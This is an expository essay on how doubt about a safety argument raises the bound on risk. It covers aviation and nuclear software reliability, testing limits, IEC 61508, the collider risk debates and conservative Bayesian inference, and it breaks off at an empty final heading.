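# Doubt about safety claims: how the chance that a safety argument is wrong changes the risk

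## What a safety claim says and how it can be wrong

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote, the argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Developers write the safety case, and a regulator or an independent assessor reviews it before the system may operate. The wider term "assurance case" also covers other properties, such as security.

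An argument can seem compelling and still reach a false conclusion. This may not matter much for a modest claim, but it matters a great deal when the claimed probability of an accident is one in a million or one in a billion, because hardly anyone would put the chance of a mistake in a long technical argument that low. Engineers and statisticians disagree about how to treat that chance.

For example, the top claim for an airliner's computer-based flight-control system is that it fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that prevents continued safe flight and landing, no more than about once in a billion hours. This claim rests on subclaims, such as that the software meets its specification and that the specification describes what the aircraft needs. Test reports, code analyses and review records are the evidence for the lowest subclaims, and the developers have to mark any of these that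 lack evidence as assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, add that each step from subclaims to a higher claim needs its own justification. If the developers split "the system is safe" into one subclaim per hazard, they must also include a side-claim that their list of hazards is complete.

Some of the assumptions are about people. If the claim holds only when pilots react to a warning in a certain way, the pilots are part of the system. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers include the pilots' training and probability of error in the analysis.

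### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure can be derived in two ways. One starts from the certification rule, which requires a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, and conclude that the failure rate must be no higher than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. The fit is rough, because at the top of their range the fleet flies for 1.5 billion hours, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ would allow one or two failures.

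The other derivation starts from the accident record. According to Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, airliners in the 1970s had about four accidents per million hours from all causes. If a tenth of those involved aircraft systems, systems caused about four accidents per ten million hours. The authorities aimed for less than one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each kill people, dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Vincent presents both the tenth and the hundred as suppositions, so the result is best read as a design target based partly on round numbers.

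A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this rate still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and the flight-control system is only one of many critical systems on board.

### Why testing cannot establish it

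It is hard to show that a system meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the rule to the flight-control system and find that assurance at the level of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

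Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA with classical statistics. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour, so their test times are correspondingly longer. One copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years.

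Fixing faults as they are found does not make the method work. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program and extrapolated it to the level of reliability that flight control requires. Finding the last fault needed to reach that level would alone have taken about 340,000 years.

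Developers therefore bring other kinds of evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined what each could contribute. A good track record helps, but if all we know about a development method is that it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance that it fails next time is still one in twelve. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. To believe in a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand-hour test, an observer essentially has to believe in it before the test starts.

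Airliners still fly, and their safety record is good. Regulators get around the difficulty by treating software differently from hardware. They accept guidance called DO-178C, under which developers follow a demanding process of design and checking. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, stress that completing this process does not entitle anyone to assign the software a failure rate. The numerical target still applies to the aircraft's systems, but for the software's contribution to it, the regulator relies on a judgement that the developers did the work well.

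### Two kinds of uncertainty

Software does not wear out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur. We can still give its failure a probability, because nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise. Uncertainty about when a system with known properties will fail is called aleatory uncertainty. For systems that have to act only on particular occasions, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, engineers express it as the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. A demand is an occasion on which the system must work, and a flight can count as one.

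A given system in a given use has a definite probability of failure on demand (pfd), but nobody knows what it is. This doubt is called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from the limits of our knowledge and includes doubt about whether the safety argument is right. Further study can reduce this uncertainty, but lowering the pfd itself requires changing the system or how people use it.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that separates a claim about how a system behaves from an assessor's confidence in that claim. A protection system goes through 4,602 test demands without a failure. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) were exactly 0.001, the chance of such a run would be 0.999 to the power of 4,602, or about 1%, and a higher pfd would make it smaller still. An assessor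 who began with no view about the pfd can therefore be 99% confident that it is below 0.001.

That conclusion needs two assumptions. Each kind of demand must occur in the test as often as it would in operation, and the testers must notice every failure. Suppose an assessor is only 95% sure that both hold, and gives the test no credit if they do not. Confidence in the claim then falls from 99% to about 94%. More testing would push the 99% closer to 100%, but overall confidence could never pass 95%.

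Daniels and Tudor doubt that anyone can meet the first assumption for most software. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter overflows on the 65,536th run. Testers could watch 65,535 correct results and feel very sure of the program just before it failed. Another program, unable to handle 29 February, could run from March 2016 for 35,040 hours without trouble and fail the next day. A defender of the statistics can reply that these tests did not represent real use, which includes long runs and leap years. That seems right, but a defender who says so grants most of Daniels and Tudor's point, because the testers would have had to know in advance which features of real use mattered.

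### A bound and the confidence in it

The same 4,602 demands also justify 90% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005, or 50% confidence that it is below about 0.00015. A bound therefore conveys little on its own, because anyone can claim a lower one by accepting less confidence. A full statement gives both the claimed bound (*q*) and the confidence that the true pfd does not exceed it. The doubt (*d*) is one minus that confidence.

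In practice, people often leave out the second number. Bishop and colleagues give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. The original requirement for its software-based protection system was a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, so the parties reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. Statistical testing after licensing supported 10⁻³ with high confidence. But at the time of the decision, it was unclear how confident the assessor was in 10⁻³, how confident the regulator needed to be, and whether "sufficiently confident" meant that everyone could treat the number as true from then on.

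Standards have mostly specified only the bound. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs), which are bands of required failure probability. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below. SIL 1 covers pfds between 0.1 and 0.01, and SIL 4 covers those between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) observed that the standard did not explicitly address how much confidence a SIL requires, even though people seemed to expect more confidence at higher levels. They did find confidence figures for narrower purposes, such as a minimum of 70% for data on hardware failure rates. Bishop and colleagues (2011) wrote more bluntly that the standard did not address confidence in the probabilities behind the SILs.

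Both remarks concern the first edition. The second edition, published in 2010 and now in force, is a little better than they suggest. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from its Part 7 that gives the failure-free history needed for each level. For SIL 2, this is 4,600 demands at 99% confidence, or 3,000 at 95%. However, the table is in an informative annex on existing software, so it is guidance and not a requirement. A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, lists new wording and examples for that annex among the changes.

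### How a claim can be false

The doubt represented by the second number has several sources. One is that the analysts may have missed a hazard. Even if they deal correctly with every hazard on their list, one they left off can cause an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the claim that the list is complete with evidence that the analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method. This is sensible, but such evidence shows directly only how careful the analysts were, and only indirectly whether they missed a hazard.

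A safety claim can also be wrong because it rests on a wrong assumption. For example, pilots may not respond as the designers expected, or a sensor may be exposed to conditions outside its range. Vincent (2021) found no systematic process in aviation for checking that the assumptions in safety assessments stay valid throughout an aircraft type's working life. Investigators may re-examine these assumptions after an accident.

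A safety claim can also be wrong because its model is mistaken. Suppose that two protection channels each have a pfd of 10⁻³, and the analyst multiplies these to get 10⁻⁶ for the pair. This is correct only if the channels fail independently. If the second channel fails on one in ten of the demands that defeat the first, the pair's true pfd is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. This is a danger with software. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written programs were each extremely reliable, but more than one of them failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Littlewood and Strigini suggest as an explanation that some inputs are hard for every team.

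A calculation or proof can contain a mistake, and the software that carries it out may have faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that someone who learns that a proof is wrong has learned nothing about the system's actual failure rate, which might be very low or very high. The same applies to other flawed arguments, whose conclusions may still be true. If a conclusion is false, the assessor still has to ask how high the probability of failure on demand (pfd) could be, because the answer largely determines how far doubt raises the worst-case bound on the risk.

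A safety claim can also start out true and become false when the system is used differently. The National Research Council notes that the Ariane 4's guidance software worked dependably in that rocket but failed catastrophically in Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its operating environment no longer held.

People who accept all of this still draw different conclusions. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, would add the doubt to the risk figure, so that the stated probability of an accident allows for the chance that the claim is false. Others want to calculate confidence through the steps of the argument, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends expressing belief in the top claim as a probability so that decision-makers know how far to trust it. Sceptics reject confidence figures altogether because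 a number without adequate grounds can stifle the judgement it is supposed to inform. The last option is to reduce doubt without measuring it, by pursuing objections until the argument is "indefeasible". Bloomfield and Rushby, who also use probabilities, apply this term to an argument when its developers have examined every credible objection and none that remains would change the decision.

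## The case for adding doubt to the risk figure

Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of one in ten million or less per flight, and that the other 10% have a probability of one in a hundred. A passenger who boards a new type, knowing nothing else about it, faces a risk of up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, expects most people who understand probability to accept this calculation. The figures are only illustrative, but almost all of the risk in this example comes from the less safe 10% of types.

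A regulator usually has to judge a single type, which either meets its claim or does not. In 2024 Bishop, Strigini and colleagues applied the same sum to this case, replacing the proportion of good types with confidence in the claim. This treats confidence as a Bayesian probability, a degree of belief that obeys the rules of probability. Someone who thinks probabilities describe only frequencies can reject this step, but then needs another way to decide how much a 10% doubt should count.

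### The worst-case bound

The next demand can end in failure in two ways. Either the claim is true and the system fails anyway, or the claim is false and the system fails. The law of total probability multiplies the chance of failure in each case by the chance of that case, and adds the results (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(failure) = P(failure | claim true) × P(claim true) + P(failure | claim false) × P(claim false)

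If the claim is true, the pfd is at most the claimed bound, *q*. If it is false, the pfd is at most *w*, the highest value that the assessor considers possible in that case. With *d* for the doubt, this gives the worst-case bound before any operation:

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − d)q + dw

The 2024 example takes a claimed bound of one in a billion, 99% confidence, and a worst value of one in a thousand:

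0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The bound is one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the developers had shown a pfd of 10⁻¹² with the same 99% confidence, the bound would still be about one in 100,000.

The following table gives the bound for the same claim of 10⁻⁹ at other levels of confidence and other worst values.

| Confidence in the claim | w = 1 | w = 10⁻³ | w = 10⁻⁶ |
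|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 99% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The claim makes up a large part of the total only in the bottom right-hand corner. The doubt term outweighs the claim when *d* is greater than about *q* divided by *w*. With a worst value of one in a thousand, an assessor would need more than 99.9999% confidence before the one-in-a-billion figure outweighed the doubt term.

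Developers who lower *q* without raising confidence in it therefore barely reduce the risk in early operation. The same effort would do more good if it reduced the doubt or limited how bad the system could be.

### What the figure means

The result is an upper bound on the expected pfd, not an estimate of the true pfd. In the 2024 example, the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the assessor's statements are a 99% chance that the pfd is 10⁻⁹ and a 1% chance that it is 10⁻³. The average is about 10⁻⁵, but the pfd is not 10⁻⁵ in either case, so it would be wrong to conclude that the aircraft will crash about once in 100,000 flights. A fuller statement of the assessor's beliefs might also give a much lower average.

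The difference matters when considering more than the next demand. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) warn against treating the bound as a fixed failure probability for each of many future demands. If each of 100,000 flights carried an independent risk of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one accident would be about 63%. Under the beliefs in the example it is only about 1%, because every flight uses the same design and the doubt about that design doesn't grow with the number of flights. If the design is good, nearly all of the flights will be safe, and if its failure rate is as high as one in a thousand, at least one accident is almost certain.

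Regulators do not normally state a risk figure that includes doubt about the safety argument, but they act as though safety claims might be wrong by requiring monitoring in service. Operators are often cautious too, introducing new systems in small numbers. Bishop and colleagues want the stated risk to reflect the same caution, so that people deciding whether to license, insure or use a system can check their decisions against it.

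In the slides for their 2024 talk, Bishop and colleagues give some reasons why this has not happened. Treating a verified claim as true is simpler, and nobody wants to defend a decision that sounds like gambling with lives. They also think people can accept "safe" as meaning a low probability of accident but dislike being unsure what that probability is. They allow that the present practice might protect the approval process from some kinds of corruption, although they think it encourages others.

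### When nothing limits the worst case

An assessor who cannot say how bad the system might be if the claim is false has to set *w* to 1, meaning that the system would be certain to fail. The bound then becomes (1 − d)q + d, or

q + d − qd

In their 2011 paper, Bishop and colleagues derive this bound in a way that also shows why no higher value is possible. They represent the assessor's belief about the unknown pfd as a probability distribution, whose average is the probability of failure on the next demand. The assessor states only a confidence of 1 − *d* that the pfd is no higher than *q*, and many distributions fit this statement. The one with the highest average places all the belief at or below *q* at *q* itself, and all the belief above *q* at 1. Bloomfield and colleagues had published the same bound in 2007.

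In this formula *q* and *d* are interchangeable, so a 1% doubt adds as much to the risk figure as a 1% chance of failure. Suppose a plant's safety case needs a figure of 0.001 for one of its systems, and the assessor wants to treat that figure as certain. To be cautious, the assessor gathers evidence for a claim ten times stronger, a pfd below 0.0001. The doubt must then be no more than about 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, so the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. Even a claim that the system never fails would require 99.9% confidence. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the required confidence is above 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would ever express such confidence or be believed if they did.

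The assessor can treat as certain here only that the probability of failure on the next demand, given everything the assessor believes, does not exceed 0.001. The system's true probability of failure on demand may still be higher.

Bishop and colleagues asked whether a common piece of informal reasoning could ever be justified. At Sizewell B, people seemed to argue that they were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴ and could therefore claim 10⁻³ and treat it as true. The abstract of the 2011 paper gives another version, in which an expert who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵ thinks it reasonable to be fully confident that it is below 10⁻³. The formula does not support this, because a doubt of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.01, ten times the figure the expert wants to use. To get down to 0.001, the expert would have to show that the pfd could not exceed about 0.1 even if the main claim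 were false.

Some software is simple enough that an expert may think it has no faults, but that belief barely changes the initial bound. An expert who is 99% confident in a pfd below 0.0005 gets a bound of 0.010495, and being 90% confident that the software is perfect lowers this only to 0.010045. The 1% doubt contributes 0.01 to the bound in both cases, and the belief in perfection reduces only the remaining 0.000495.

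Bishop and colleagues themselves call the result disappointing and too conservative to be useful when it is based on prior belief alone. They consider the method more useful once the system has run for some time without failing. The result is so conservative because the assessor has specified so little of the distribution. As the assessor specifies more of it, the worst case moves towards the answer from an ordinary Bayesian calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes this point for software that has already been in operation.

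### A smoother spread of belief

Doubt raises the expected pfd even when belief is spread smoothly around a most likely value, so the case does not depend on imagining a system that is certain to fail. Bloomfield and colleagues showed this with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the pfd follows a bell curve. Reactor safety studies often use this distribution for uncertain failure rates. It suits small probabilities because an assessor who thinks the most likely pfd is 0.003 can easily imagine that it is 0.03, but it cannot be below zero.

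A parameter σ measures the spread. If μ is the centre of the bell curve, the most likely pfd (the mode) is exp(μ − σ²) and the average (the mean) is exp(μ + σ²/2). Dividing the second by the first gives exp(1.5σ²), or, in powers of ten,

log₁₀(mean/mode) ≈ 0.65σ²

The mean and the mode are equal when there is no spread. Bloomfield and colleagues put the mean at about ten times the mode when σ is 1.2 and about a hundred times the mode when σ is 1.7. These figures are rounded up from the formula's values of about 9 and 76.

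Neither spread is extreme. A σ of 1.2 means being about two-thirds sure that the true pfd lies within a factor of 3.3 of the middle of the distribution. For a σ of 1.7, the factor is 5.5. Many honest judgements about new software must be at least that uncertain.

Their worked example concerns SIL 2, which covers pfd values between 0.001 and 0.01. An assessor thinks the most likely pfd is 0.003, well inside that band, and is about 67% confident that the system is in SIL 2 or better. The mean pfd is then about 0.01, at the edge of SIL 1. Some safety assessors already downgrade a system by one level when the evidence leaves them unsure, and this result gives some support to that practice.

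The choice of distribution still matters a lot. If an assessor gave a 67% chance that the pfd was below 0.01 and set no limit on it for the remaining 33%, the worst-case bound would be about 0.34. The log-normal mean is about a thirtieth of that. Bloomfield and colleagues repeated some of their calculations with another lopsided distribution, the gamma, to show that the results did not depend much on using the log-normal. But both distributions fall away smoothly, so neither allows for a mistake that leaves a system hundreds of times worse than anyone expected. The smooth curves show that ordinary vagueness is enough to raise the risk, while the two-part formula covers the possibility that the whole assessment is mistaken.

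### Arguments about catastrophes

The same reasoning appeared separately in philosophy. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with events that could kill a large part of humanity, for which scientific reports often give very low probabilities. The *Journal of Risk Research* published the article in 2010. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the report's argument, a report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its own argument is sound. What a decision-maker needs is

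P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

They imagine a report that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even a report concluding that a catastrophe is impossible does not show that P(X) is zero, because that conclusion depends on the argument being sound.

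This formula looks like the engineers' one, but Bishop and colleagues divide the possibilities by whether the claim is true, while Ord and colleagues divide them by whether the argument is sound. Because some flawed arguments have true conclusions, the chance of a flaw will often be greater than the chance that the claim is false, and the risk given a flaw will often be lower than the risk given a false claim. An assessor who combined Ord and colleagues' chance of a flaw with Bishop and colleagues' worst value for the risk would exaggerate the danger.

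Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate roughly how often arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical papers found that journals retracted about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Retractions are weak evidence about safety cases, which reviewers check differently, and a retracted paper may still have reached the right answer. Even so, a flaw rate of one in a billion looks absurdly low given these figures.

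They then split soundness into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as Newtonian mechanics. The model applies the theory to the particular case, for example by choosing which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation works out what the model implies. Theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, and the calculation has to be correct. The chance that all three hold is

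P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

If each factor were 99.9%, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%.

History offers examples of each kind of failure:

- In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which generates heat inside the planet, so the theory was inadequate.
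- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Castle Bravo is the most worrying of these for a safety assessor, because the experts knew the theory and had good reason to be careful. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues note that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. They assume that risk analysts do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of one in a thousand per simple calculation. That rate is a guess, but separating calculation errors from errors in the theory or model helps show where checking is needed, since repeating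 the arithmetic will not reveal a missing reaction in the model.

### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One concern was that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the atomic nuclei around it into more of itself. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, physicists pointed to cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. Dar and colleagues (1999) used this argument to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

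Their analysis needed about 30 steps. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the claimed risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to notice on a planet that had been destroyed.

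After allowing for the gap, however, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, which is lower than the original figure. The case shows that experts can miss a serious flaw in an important safety argument, but also that a flawed argument can have a sound conclusion. Readers who cite it only for the first point overstate how much a flaw adds to the risk.

For the Large Hadron Collider, the main fear was that a microscopic black hole would grow and swallow the planet. The LHC Safety Assessment Group used evidence from cosmic rays and the survival of dense stars to conclude in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that such black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Giddings and Mangano had been more careful in the detailed study behind this conclusion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the controversy, notes that they admitted they could not guarantee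 that the Earth would trap black holes made by cosmic rays in every scenario.

The structure of Giddings and Mangano's argument impressed Ord and colleagues more than the Group's confident wording did. The argument had three layers, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one is wrong. The first was that black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, any stable ones would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth and other bodies would then have stopped those made by cosmic rays, and the fact that these did no harm is evidence of safety. If both arguments failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

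Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report should not be the final word. They counted the loss as at least 6.5 billion deaths, the world's population at the time, and supposed for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of a flaw, multiplied by the chance of disaster if there is one, would then have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If one such argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, which they considered a generous assumption, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume a figure that low without a specific argument for it.

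That conclusion is fragile. In their own example of the one-in-a-billion report, Ord and colleagues assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. With that value, the collider passes the test if the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000 but fails if it is one in a thousand. Nobody has measured either figure, and they admit that we have very little idea what the chance of disaster given a flaw should be. A correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, a 2008 magazine report on a talk by Ord, gives his overall estimate of the chance of disaster as between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The collider has since run without disaster, as even someone who accepted the higher figure would have expected.

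*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that most of the upper limit on the collider's risk must come from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. That is right for an upper limit with *w* set to 1, but it would be wrong to quote the chance of a flaw as the chance of disaster.

### Objections

One objection is that doubt could also lower the figure, since the true risk might be lower than a flawed argument implies. Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general, but when the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower. Correcting the argument could therefore reduce the figure by at most one in a billion, but could raise it by far more. If the argument instead predicted that an event was almost certain, doubt would lower the figure. The objection does not arise in the engineers' version, where a false claim means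 by definition that the pfd is above *q*. This reasoning establishes only the direction of the change, and its size depends on *d* and *w*.

Another objection is that any argument can be doubted, so the method would forbid everything. Mangano, who worked at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, complained after Ord's talk that he could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error to anything. According to Reason, Ord answered that the method should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. This sounds like an arbitrary exception, because the formula holds for every risk. The article gives a better answer, which is that doubt makes a noticeable difference only when the claimed probability is very small, and deserves attention only when the stakes are high. Raising a 10% risk to 10.001% would change nobody's decision, and an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire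 is not worth studying.

Dropping a pencil is a harder case, because nobody can prove that it will not destroy the world, and the stakes could not be higher. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer is reasonable, but it means that doubt adds to the risk only when someone can describe how the harm might happen. That is easy to do for aircraft and reactors, but the physicists and their critics disagreed about whether it could be done for colliders.

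Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, goes further and calls it a fallacy to argue against colliders from dangers that nobody can specify. He was criticizing a popular article, but his reasoning would also apply to the work of Ord and colleagues. He distinguishes established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, from subjective ones, which rest on assumptions that nobody has checked against similar cases, and he thinks it is folly to act on the subjective kind. This is a fair warning against treating an invented *d* or *w* as a finding. But the safety figure for strangelets also rested on a chain of assumptions, with no record of similar experiments behind it, so by his reasoning nobody should be reassured by that figure either.

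The worry about endless doubt is also a logical one, because every new argument offered in support can itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues agree that doubt never reaches zero but point out that a second, independent argument can shrink it. As with two protection channels, independence is hard to achieve, because two teams can share the same mistaken theory. Ord and colleagues also apply the objection to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that the method's figure of one in a million is right, the revised estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶. That is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original figure.

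The most serious objection is that *w* is arbitrary, and the slides for the 2024 talk show how strongly the bound depends on it. Bishop and colleagues consider an aircraft type with a claimed accident probability of one in a million per flight and 90% confidence in the claim. With *w* set to 1, the bound for the first flight is about one in ten. Nobody believes that a newly certified airliner is that likely to crash on its first flight, so the assessor must know something that the formula leaves out. At the other extreme, suppose an assessor could be sure that the claim was wrong by no more than a factor of 100, which Bloomfield and colleagues mention but think harder to defend. With 99% confidence in the claim, the bound would then be less than twice the claimed probability.

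The best reply is that safety cases often contain the missing knowledge but make no use of it. Strigini gives the example of developers who claim 10⁻⁷ and could add that, if this were wrong, other facts would still support 10⁻⁴. That second statement is a fallback claim. If the main claim were certain, it would be superfluous, yet regulators are glad to see such material, and the formula explains why they should be. Suppose that confidence in the main claim is 90%, that confidence in the fallback is 99% if the main claim is false, and that nothing limits the pfd if both are false:

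0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × (0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.001

Without the fallback claim, the bound would be about 0.1, a hundred times higher. So adding a modest claim that people can strongly believe lowers the bound on the early risk more than further improving the main claim would. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a similar choice for AI developers between making a very strong safety claim with less confidence and making a weaker one with more.

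A fallback claim helps only if it can survive the mistake that defeats the main claim. A simple hardware shutdown system behind complex software is a good candidate, since a fault in the program need not affect it, but a second analysis by the same team, using the same list of hazards, is a poor one. Even with a good fallback, the value of *w* is still a judgement, but it is about particular equipment and evidence that other people can examine. Accident-free operation provides a further check on *w*, because operators would soon notice a system that failed on one flight in ten.

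## How accident-free operation lowers the bound

A system that fails on one demand in ten has about a 0.5% chance of completing 50 demands safely. After 50 safe demands, an assessor can therefore largely discount a pfd of 1 in 10. A pfd of 1 in 100 remains plausible, because such a system gets through 50 demands about 60% of the time. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues worked out how far a safe record lowers the worst-case bound. Their method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, updates beliefs in the usual Bayesian way. It is conservative because it starts from the least favourable prior distribution (the spread of belief before the evidence arrives) that fits the few beliefs an assessor will state.

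### The least favourable prior

The assessor's only stated belief is that the pfd is no higher than *q*, with confidence 1 − *d*. Before any operation, the worst prior puts a probability of 1 − *d* at *q* and the rest at 1. A single safe demand rules out a pfd of 1, since a system that always fails could not have succeeded. Bishop and colleagues proved that the new worst-case prior still has only two points, with a probability of 1 − *d* at *q* and the rest at some value *z* between *q* and 1.

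Bayes' theorem then multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that pfd would have survived *n* demands. The average of the updated beliefs is the new bound:

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ [(1 − d)(1 − q)ⁿq + d(1 − z)ⁿz] / [(1 − d)(1 − q)ⁿ + d(1 − z)ⁿ]

Here *z* is the value that makes the right-hand side largest. Raising *z* further above *q* adds risk but makes the safe record less likely, so the worst value is an intermediate one. It moves towards *q* as safe demands accumulate.

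Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in a pfd below 0.0005 and then sees 50 demands without a failure. The worst value of *z* is about 0.02, or one failure in 50 demands. A system with that pfd would survive the 50 demands about 36% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a system with a pfd of 0.0005. The probability assigned to *z* therefore falls from 1% to about 0.37%, and the bound is roughly 0.0005 + 0.0037 × 0.0197, or 0.000573. The table gives more of Bishop and colleagues' results for the same claim.

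| Safe demands | Bound at 90% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

The two-point prior is the most pessimistic prior consistent with the one belief the assessor stated, and nobody has to believe in it. It changes with every demand because *z* changes. After 1,000 demands, the worst *z* has fallen to about 0.0015, but its probability is still about 0.37%. So the worst-case doubt about the claim hardly shrinks between the 50th demand and the 1,000th. The safe record lowers the bound by limiting how far wrong the claim can be if it is false.

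### How many safe demands it takes

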